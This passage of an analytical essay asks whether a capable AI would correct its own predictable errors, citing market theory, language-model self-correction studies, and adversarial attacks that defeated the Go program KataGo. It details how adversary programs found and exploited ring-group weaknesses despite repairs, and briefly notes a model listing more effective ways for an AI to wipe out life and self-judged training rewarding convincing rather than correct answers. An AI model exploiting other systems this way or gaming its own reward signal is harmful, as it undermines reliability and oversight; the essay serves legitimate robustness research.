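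A plain average would have done better here, as it often does in practice. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the unweighted average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. Traders can recover some of this benefit by adjusting their beliefs towards the price. If the price has drifted to 42 cents and each trader moves his belief halfway towards it, the pessimist now bets as if the probability were 41%, and the optimist as if it were 51%. The optimist is much closer to the truth, so he gains money on average and the price moves back towards 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds that when traders learn naively from prices, prices can be more accurate than the most accurate trader. A single learner can do the same by mixing its current overall forecast into each hypothesis.

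Selection also makes a learner slow to respond when the world changes. Suppose the event in the first example happened 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds and 50% of the time afterwards. The 0.5 hypothesis would then be correct, but it would need nearly 2,900 more rounds to regain equal weight. The problem can be worse for traders, who may not get the chance to recover. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) models a market in which rational investors all choose the same well-diversified portfolio and outperform everyone else for long periods, until an unforeseen change ruins them all at once. The survivors are some of the irrational investors who had each put everything into one randomly chosen asset.

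Beygelzimer and colleagues slowed selection in a simulated market by having traders bet only a fifth of what Kelly's formula recommends. Wealth remained more evenly spread, and the price behaved like an average that discounted each earlier round by a further 4%. Such a price can adapt to change more quickly, but it also fluctuates when nothing has changed.

### Where new hypotheses come from

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main purpose of competition is to find out things that nobody knew. Nobody would hold a race if everyone already knew who would win, and competition between firms is likewise useful because nobody knows beforehand which products or methods will succeed. On this view, an economy starts without a list of all the ideas worth testing.

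Competition does not always produce the discovery, though. Mandler describes a case in which building a new type of equipment would reveal whether an innovation works, and the knowledge would be worth more to society than the equipment costs. But firms expect that if the test succeeds, the price of the output will be too low to repay the investment, so none of them builds the equipment and no one learns whether the innovation works.

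A single learner can reduce the problem by starting with a very long list of hypotheses. A million hypotheses raise the bound on its extra loss to only 13.8, but the program has to compute the forecast of every one. Logical inductors keep adding new trading strategies indefinitely. In either case, the program must be able to express the true hypothesis and have time to evaluate it. A trader who brings an idea from outside the program is not limited in this way.

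### Is training a form of selection?

Developers train today's large AI systems by gradient descent, not by reweighting a list of hypotheses. A program measures the system's loss on some examples, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

In one simple case, gradient descent and selection use the same ratio. Suppose an event happens after a forecast gave it probability p, the weighted average of the probabilities pᵢ given by fixed hypotheses. The log loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to the weight of hypothesis i is −pᵢ/p. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by pᵢ/p, while gradient descent adds a small multiple of pᵢ/p and then adjusts the weights so that they still sum to 1. In the example with Carla and David, the ratio is 1.23 for her belief and 0.77 for his, so both methods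 shift weight from his to hers.

A neural network has no fixed list of predictors, and gradient descent changes the predictors it has, so training can produce a rule that nobody wrote down. This gives the network some of the benefit that a market gets when new traders enter. But each step changes the network only slightly, so training may never reach a much better rule if all the small changes on the way to it make the predictions worse.

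Training also corrects only the errors the loss function penalizes. Suppose developers train a system to estimate house prices from surveyors' valuations, which average 5% more than the houses later sell for. A correct estimate of the sale price then counts as an error, and training will push the system away from it. Anyone with the sales records can predict the direction of the system's mistakes, and more training on the same valuations will not help. A betting market would have the same fault if its contracts paid out according to valuations. An investor in shares is better protected, because he eventually receives the dividends the company pays, whatever anyone thought the company was worth.

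Some errors add almost nothing to the training loss because the examples rarely or never reveal them. If only one example in a million concerns a house on unstable ground, a system can overvalue all such houses by half and hardly increase its average loss. In a market, a specialist could make a living by trading against that one mistake.

### Learners built as economies

Some researchers have built learners whose parts trade with each other. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, described in 1999, is a collection of small programs that each have their own money. At each step, the programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, changes the state of the problem, and collects the next winner's bid. The program that acts last receives the reward for a solution. A program that makes progress can therefore profit without receiving the final reward, because the next winner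 may bid more than it paid. Programs that lose their money disappear and random variation produces new ones, much as traders leave and enter a market.

Baum tested it on puzzles that involve stacking coloured blocks in a given order. A later version, by Baum and Igor Durdanovic, started from random code and came to solve almost all random puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods they tried managed at most 8. Their economy also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results were impressive for 2000, but solving a puzzle doesn't show that no observer could have found a better move.

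Other work connects such economies with ordinary machine learning. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014) presents a market in which each trader pursues only its own goal, yet the trading as a whole optimises a single objective, so a suitable market can solve a learning problem. *Cortical prediction markets* (Balduzzi, 2014) applies a similar idea to the brain, treating model neurons as agents that earn scores for useful signals and pass incentives back to one another. Networks built this way learned simple tasks.

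Michael Chang and colleagues returned to Baum's design in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agents also buy and sell the right to act, but the winner of each auction pays the second-highest bid, so every agent does best by bidding what the right is worth to it. When only one agent is good at a task, however, the second-highest bid is low, and the agent that brought the problem to that point gets too little for its work. Chang's team therefore gave each agent a copy that bids against it. The copy adds no new ideas, but like a second insider in Kyle's market, it prevents the original from keeping the gain to itself. In small experiments, the resulting societies of agents showed some advantage in adapting to new tasks. The agents still learned only from the rewards that the designers had chosen, so trading could not correct a mistake in those rewards.

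## Would a smarter mind correct its errors before an observer saw them?

No traders earn money by correcting a single AI's estimates. The main argument for presuming the AI efficient anyway is that it would correct them itself. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star would correct for any overestimate a human could foresee, and only then give its answer.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's Arbital article turned this into a short proof with two premises:

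1. An AI does not knowingly keep a bias. If it knew of one, it would correct it.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own estimates.

Suppose a human could predict one of the AI's errors. By the second premise, the AI could predict it too, and by the first, it would already have corrected it. So humans can't predict any of the AI's errors, and the AI is efficient at every task.

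### When the argument holds

In one case the conclusion follows from probability theory alone. Write y for the true value, Ω for everything the observer knows and F for everything the AI knows. Suppose the AI's estimate is a = E[y | F], the average value of y given F. Its expected error is then zero in every situation that F can distinguish. If F includes everything in Ω, each situation the observer can distinguish is a mixture of those situations, so

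E[a − y | Ω] = E[ E[a − y | F] | Ω ] = 0.

To avoid errors an observer could see, the AI only has to know everything the observer knows and make full use of it. It doesn't have to think about the observer or look for its own mistakes.

However intelligent an AI is, it may not know everything an observer knows. A neighbour who has seen a cellar flood can predict that an AI working from sales records will overvalue the house, however well it reasons. Telling the AI about the flood removes this advantage. Making full use of the information is harder, because some calculations take longer than anyone has. A real system will always fall short of E[y | F] on some questions, and the argument holds only if no human can notice these shortfalls.

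### Knowing about an error without correcting it

A company's known mistakes can last when nobody can profit by correcting them, as with the chief executive whose failings investors had recognised for years. Yudkowsky adds that if economic theory did predict that companies are efficient, anyone could get the best nuclear plant humans can imagine by paying a company under a well-designed contract. Most companies don't even run internal prediction markets, where employees could bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time.

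The same investors who see the executive's failings make the company's shares hard to beat through their trades. Their ability is the same in both cases, but they can make money by correcting the share price and not by correcting the executive. Nobody pays anyone to correct a single AI's next estimate either, so its efficiency would have to come from ability alone.

One could reply that a company is a poor comparison because an AI has no board to persuade. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, about *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a film in which an AI tries to wipe out life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. When they asked for more effective methods, the model listed many. They conclude that even this model was smart enough to know better than the film's villain. However, it was criticising someone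 else's plan, and only after a person asked it to.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat their own mistakes in the same way. In one condition, the user's message contained an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui placed the same error at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. A model that corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply cannot be short of knowledge. Tsui defined the blind spot as

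1 − (share corrected in its own reply)/(share corrected in the user's message).

Across 14 openly available models that had no special training in long reasoning, models were on average 64.5% less likely to correct an error in their own replies than the same error made by a user. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 out of 100 errors by users would correct only about 28 of the same errors in its own replies.

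Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could already correct most of these errors. Tsui traced the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing and fixing a mistake. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, are trained on many such corrections and had little or no blind spot. This failure can therefore be fixed, and the first premise is more plausible for reasoning models than for other models.

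The planted errors probably make the problem look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they left those uncorrected, though it may explain the rest.

Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough either. As *AhaPro* (2026) points out, a model that detects a conflict in its reasoning may fail to think of a better hypothesis, or may think of one and not adopt it. Its explanation of the error can also be unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading language models, found that such explanations can be inconsistent with the model's own accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

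### Better on average, worse on one question

The second premise has a different weakness. Being better at a task usually means being better on average, so a human can still be better on a particular question. Suppose an AI values 100 kinds of house. It misjudges its own bias by 1 percentage point on 99 of them, but on houses built over old mines it sees no bias when its valuations are 30% too high. A surveyor who specialises in mining areas knows about this error, but misjudges the AI's bias on every other kind of house by 5 points. The AI's average mistake about its own bias is 1.29 points and the surveyor's is 4.95. The AI is nearly four times better on average at predicting its own errors, but the surveyor can still exploit its valuations of houses over old mines.

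The proof therefore needs the stronger premise that the AI can predict every one of its errors that any human can predict, which is almost the conclusion itself. Defining a superintelligence as something with this ability makes the proof valid, but leaves open whether a given AI has it.

Observers can also choose where to look. An AI that answers a million questions a day may have only a moment to check each answer, while an observer can spend a year on one of them. The AI might see a mistake immediately if it rechecked the answer, but it has to decide which of the million answers to recheck. In a heavily traded market, thousands of specialists divide the search for mistakes among themselves, and each has a reason to look where others haven't.

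Yudkowsky's condition is just as demanding. He says that an epistemically efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human or human institution uses. Markets are human institutions, so an AI that is efficient relative to all of humanity would have to predict share prices at least as well as the stock market does. For instrumental efficiency, the agent must also be able to search at least as wide a range of strategies as humans can. If an AI cannot represent the surveyor's idea, more checking will not help it.

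The commenter who equated efficiency with being "smarter in every way" thought the only fundamental change at that threshold is how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. As a first step in safety research, they were willing to assume an AI that is efficient relative to an average college graduate, a much weaker assumption than efficiency relative to every specialist.

The reply was that efficiency is "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power", and that an AI that is not efficient at chess could not play it at a superhuman level. But as Yudkowsky himself noted, the chess programs of the time were superhuman without being efficient. A Go program far stronger than any professional also kept an error that amateurs can see. Enough additional ability might still produce efficiency.

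### Asking the same person twice

Checking one's own work removes some kinds of error much better than others. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 50 are random slips and 50 follow from a false belief about flood insurance. Each check catches 80% of the remaining slips but none of the insurance errors, because the system relies on the same false belief when it checks. After three checks, fewer than one slip remains on average, along with all 50 insurance errors. The system is much more accurate, with about half as many errors, but it is hardly more efficient, because anyone who understands flood insurance can predict nearly all the errors that remain.

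In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports that averaging reduced the mean squared error of the first guess in that experiment from 555 to 508 when the second guess followed immediately, and from 542 to 447 when it came three weeks later. Steegen's team also ran a preregistered repeat of the experiment with new participants and found a gain in both conditions.

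Averaging a guess with another person's reduces error more than averaging it with a second guess of one's own. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Averaging a student's first guess with a simple second guess reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points. Other students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis. Averaging their two guesses reduced the error by 4.1 points. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1 points.

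The benefit of the special instructions is in dispute. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* reanalysed the data and argued that the difference between the two groups disappears under other measures of accuracy. It suggests that people may know when they cannot improve on a first answer, and repeat it unless told to change it. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) listed eight publications, the earliest from 1932, in support of the simpler claim that averaging one person's guesses helps.

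The largest test, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), used 1.2 million guesses from three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. To win €100,000, visitors estimated how many small objects were in a container, and many entered more than once. Averaging five or ten guesses by one person was less accurate than averaging one guess from each of two people.

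They explain this by dividing each error into three parts: a bias that everyone shares, a personal bias, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the personal biases. After adjusting for players' improvement with practice, the variance of the personal biases was about twice that of the noise. Two guesses by the same person therefore have a correlation, r, of about 2/3 once the shared bias is set aside. The effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1/r, so any number of guesses by one person is worth at most one guess each from about 1.5 people.

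Adding more people does not remove a bias that everyone shares. In 2015, the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high.

Waiting made a person's guesses more independent. Averaging two guesses made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16–18%, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. The players chose for themselves when to guess, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.

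Skill can make a second look less useful. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. After 12 practice rounds with the correct answers, people's first guesses had about a fifth of the squared error of guesses by people without practice. But the trained participants gave almost the same answer each time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped. Fiechter and Kornell estimated that averaging unlimited guesses from one trained person would leave seven times the squared error of a large trained group. If an AI resembles these participants, training will make it more accurate but its second opinion less informative.

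### Language models marking their own work

Averaging repeated guesses is a crude form of self-checking. A language model can do more by criticising its reasoning and rewriting its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time struggled to do this without outside feedback, and sometimes gave worse answers after trying. Recent results are better but depend heavily on the task.

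Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had newer models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Other tasks included a mixed set of difficult reasoning problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The table shows some results as percentages of all questions.

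| Model | Task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Logical formulas | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Logical formulas | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 10.56% | 9.32% |

On the logical formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview finished with a perfect score. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. In a word game, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and did worse as a result. Stav and colleagues caution that later models may behave differently.

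Self-correction thus worked best where checking is much easier than solving. An outsider could also check those answers with little effort, so these results support a presumption of efficiency for errors that are easy to verify. On specialist questions, the checker often needs nearly as much knowledge as the solver. *MatSciBench* (2025) gives this explanation for its results on materials science, where five models without extended reasoning revised their answers, improving 233 and worsening 342.

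Stronger models may also make errors that are harder for them to find. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected only 17% of its errors on a set of mathematics problems, while the two weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. The study suggests that strong models avoid shallow mistakes, so the errors they still make are deeper. But the most accurate model made only 30 errors and corrected about five, so the difference could easily be chance. With several rounds of reflection, one of the weaker models corrected 61% of its errors, even though it detected only 10% of them.

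Reasoning models do much of their checking as they go. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that every model recovered from some of them, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Once a reasoning model has reached a first complete answer, further reflection rarely helps. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that usually fewer than 2% of these later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These results suggest that reasoning models catch many slips before they reach an answer, and that more reflection would not reveal most of the errors that remain.

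These experiments measure how often a model's answers are right, not whether its errors are predictably biased. A model could fail to correct many errors and still be efficient if nobody could predict the direction of those errors. But the experiments show that the two-premise proof cannot simply assume that a model will find and fix its own mistakes.

### What outside feedback adds

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains why running software that may be faulty helps an AI more than reflecting on it again. A second pass over the same material may repeat the false premise or elaborate on the same mistaken conclusion, whereas a failed test is new evidence that did not come from the suspect reasoning. It can contradict a belief that both the original answer and the model's own check relied on, much as a trader can learn from a loss that he was wrong even if his analysis still looks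 sound to him.

To correct its errors before an observer sees them, an AI needs accurate feedback in time to act on it. A failed test may show that something is wrong without showing why, and a faulty test pushes the AI towards a wrong answer. An AI that writes software can run its program within seconds, but one that forecasts house prices two years ahead has to wait two years to find out whether it was wrong. The AI also needs the same feedback in ordinary use as it had during development.

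## Can opponents built into training replace outside ones?

Games give a learning program accurate feedback within minutes, because the rules determine who has won. They also let a program learn by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. A mistake by one copy gives the other a chance to win, so nobody outside has to find the mistake first. Self-play might therefore correct a single system's mistakes the way arbitrageurs correct a wrong price.

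### What self-play should achieve

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. Suppose two people play rock, paper, scissors for $1 a round. If one of them chooses among the three options at random with equal probability, no opponent can expect to win anything from her, so her exploitability is zero. If she instead plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, so her exploitability is 25 cents a round.

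Even in this game, simple self-play can get stuck in a cycle. A program that always learns the best reply to its latest version will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never improves. In 1951, George Brown described fictitious play, in which each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, that average approaches a strategy with an exploitability of zero. In rock, paper, scissors, that means playing each option one third of the time.

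*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) mentions such results as a reason to hope that self-play makes programs hard to exploit. But the results apply to idealised learners, which can work out the exact best reply in every situation a game can produce. How close a real program comes to this ideal depends on how much of the game its training covers.

### A poker program with almost nothing left to exploit

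One real program, Cepheus, came very close. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, extended from a 2015 article) presents the strategy it computed for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ points at which a player must make a decision. Cepheus learned by self-play between two algorithms that minimise regret. A player's regret is how much more the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned than the player did.

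If both sides have low regret, both are hard to exploit. Suppose two learners play many hands, A earns u per hand on average, B therefore earns −u, and each has average regret of at most ε. A could then have earned at most u + ε per hand with any one strategy against the mixture of strategies B used, and B could have earned at most −u + ε against A's mixture. Let v be A's earnings per hand when both sides play perfectly. B can earn at least −v against anything A does by playing perfectly, so −v ≤ −u + ε, which means that u ≤ v + ε. The best possible opponent of B's mixture therefore earns at most v + 2ε, so that mixture's exploitability is at most 2ε. The same argument applies to A's mixture. As the two learners keep playing, their average regret shrinks towards zero, and so does this bound, without either needing an outside opponent.

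The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. The team then calculated that a perfect opponent could win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy. If the big blind, the unit of stakes, is $10, that is just under one cent a hand. Bowling and his colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play is too short to detect so small a weakness with confidence. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would complete about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the player's lifetime average per hand would have a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. Even a player who exploited Cepheus perfectly would have more than one chance in 20 of finishing behind.

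Cepheus didn't need outside opponents because its training covered the whole game. In every round of training, it revised its decision in every possible situation, including those it would almost never reach in its own play. An opponent gains almost nothing by steering the game into an unusual situation, because Cepheus plays nearly perfectly there too.

Earlier poker programs show that a program's playing record reveals little about how exploitable it is. The table gives their losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

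| Program | Loss to the best possible opponent | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | 0 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean did at least as well against Cepheus as the 2008 version, but it was 65% more exploitable. A tournament wouldn't have revealed this, because the top programs beat each other by only tiny margins. Researchers didn't learn how exploitable the programs were until 2011, when a faster method let them calculate the best reply to each one.

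The table also shows that an unexploitable strategy is not necessarily the most profitable one. Cepheus won 18.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean 2009, while the best reply would have won 440.8. An observer who knew Hyperborean's weaknesses could have named a far better strategy, so if the goal was to win as much as possible, Cepheus was not instrumentally efficient relative to that observer. Low exploitability limits what others can gain at a program's expense, which is closer to what people mean by a market that is hard to beat.

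### The Go program that lost to a poor player

Nobody can calculate exploitability in the board game Go because it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A Go program has to learn from a tiny sample and generalise to the rest. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and searches possible continuations before it moves. It trained on games against itself, so the positions it learned from were mostly those that arise when both sides play like KataGo.

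Wang's team trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. During training it could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network, so KataGo did not learn from the games it lost. The adversary began by playing at random and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. The researchers expected self-play to have removed any weakness that was easy to find.

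Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary exploited a mistake in how KataGo ended games. The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the procedure against the repaired program, a new adversary found a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges whether large groups of stones that form a ring are safe from capture.

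This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search lowered the adversary's win rate to 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, though at ten million KataGo would need over an hour for each move on a good home computer. The adversary never searched more than 600 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and a later estimate put the figure at 10%.

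An adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on a program's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more often. Two perfect players who play each colour equally often would each win half the games on average. A program that loses 97% of its games to an adversary therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo easily beats amateurs, and most amateurs can beat the adversary, so the three form a circle like rock, paper and scissors. Earlier research had argued that such circles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger.

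A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of online games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

In games it was about to lose, KataGo usually gave itself a more than 99% chance of winning, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. An amateur who knew about the weakness could see that this estimate was far too high. In these positions, KataGo was neither epistemically nor instrumentally efficient relative to that amateur, though in an ordinary game the same amateur would almost always be wrong to question its moves. Extra search gave KataGo a chance to correct itself before moving, but the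 search relied on the same network that had misjudged the ring.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang's team knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. For years, an expert who assumed that KataGo was right would usually have been correct, because ordinary games rarely led to the positions where it was wrong. That assumption became unreliable when an opponent could deliberately steer the game into those positions.

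Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. People have since used the expert's approach to beat several other leading programs. These programs had not played each other during training, but they had learned in similar ways.

### Three attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. This was enough to stop the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, increasing the total computing power used to train it by about half. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

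Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two that were more ambitious. They trained new adversaries against each repaired program. The table shows how often the adversaries won and how much computing power their training took, as a share of what the target program had used.

| KataGo version attacked | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of computing power |
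|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
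| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

Training on known positions did not remove the weakness. One adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 version by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which the program gives away two stones for no benefit. Another adversary again won with ring-shaped groups. The developer added positions from both adversaries to the training, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to an adversary that built larger rings.

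For the second repair, Tseng's team trained the defender and the adversary in turn. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. But after nine rounds, the final adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 positions per move. An adversary that had never played any of the earlier defenders won 81% at 512 positions per move, using 5% of the defender's computing power.

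The nine rounds did help the defender. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and the one that did better had needed 26% of the defender's computing power. But the repaired program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used the same amount of search.

The adversaries in all nine rounds used ring-shaped groups that differed in size, location and the stones inside. People find these differences trivial, and a novice who has heard the basic rule can defend against all the rings. The program apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the rule.

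The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety locally, a method that fails when the group is large. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. With twice as much search, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted from the original one. Adapting the adversary took about 73% as much computing power as training the new program, which had trained far less than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also mention a concurrent study in which a program combining the two designs was more robust than a similar convolutional program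 but still vulnerable.

Since a different kind of network did not help, Tseng's team considers self-play itself a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may have little reason to explore unusual positions. If both copies rate a ring-shaped group as safe, neither will attack it, so neither ever loses a game because of the mistake and training does not correct it. A market has the same problem when all its traders misread the same tax refund.

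This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Their results suggest that the explanation is incomplete, because the repaired programs had faced many ring-shaped groups and an opponent that could attack them, yet new variants still defeated the programs. A lack of varied opponents can explain why KataGo did not discover the weakness by itself. It can explain why part of the weakness remained after training on it only if KataGo also generalised poorly from the examples.

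### Opponents with a different aim

A designer can add variety by giving some of the opponents a different goal. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program it presented in 2019 for StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build economies and armies in real time without seeing everything their opponents do. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agents:

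- Main agents play against themselves and against past members of the league, and meet the opponents that give them the most trouble more often.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all past members of the league, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter may rely on a trick that any other opponent could defeat, as KataGo's adversary did. Once the trick succeeds, training pushes the main agents to correct the weakness. The designers also reset the exploiters periodically so that they would search for new weaknesses. Main exploiters play the role of arbitrageurs, and the resets are a limited version of new traders entering the market. In 44 days, twelve agents produced a league of almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

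The researchers tested the value of this variety in a smaller setting, with one map and one match-up. On a measure of exploitability where higher scores mean less exploitable, a league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. Another test measured how badly agents forgot how to beat old opponents. Agents trained by plain self-play earned high ratings, but their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%. For agents that spent half their games on past opponents, chosen for their difficulty, that average was 71%.

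These results support the idea that opponents inside training can replace some of the outside ones. However, some of AlphaStar's variety came from human players. Its agents began by imitating human games, and a penalty discouraged them from moving too far from human play. Agents that learned without human data were much weaker. The designers thought a program was very unlikely to stumble on certain strategies, because a new kind of army might become useful only after thousands of precise actions. Human players had already discovered those strategies while competing with each other.

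AlphaStar's ranking also does not show that the league removed the kind of weakness KataGo had, since KataGo too had an excellent record until somebody trained a program to beat it. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its human opponents could not study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

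Libratus, a poker program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, made direct use of outside opponents. It played two-player poker in which players can bet any amount, a far larger game than the one Cepheus solved. Libratus computed its basic strategy in advance for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four top professionals and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

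Between days of play, Libratus examined the professionals' bet sizes, looked for likely weaknesses in its own strategy, and computed better play for those situations. Carnegie Mellon University contrasts this with the usual approach of finding and exploiting an opponent's mistakes, which leaves a program open to exploitation if the opponent changes strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, someone who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock will lose when that opponent switches to scissors.

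The division of labour resembles a market. The professionals had a reason to look for bets that Libratus handled badly, and Libratus used the bets they found to decide which of its many gaps to repair first. It made the repairs itself and did not have to copy the professionals' strategy. Its method depended on opponents good enough to find the important gaps, and on repairing those gaps before the professionals could win much from them.

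### When the player is also the referee

In Go and poker, the rules determine who has won, regardless of how a program judges its own play. A language model that trains on its own answers often has no such independent check. Developers can have the model judge whether its answers are correct, reward the ones it accepts and repeat the process, but any mistakes it makes in judging then affect the reward.

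Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what this does to accuracy. Small Qwen3 language models answered school mathematics questions and judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then taught each model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou used a separate answer key, kept out of training, to measure how many answers were correct.

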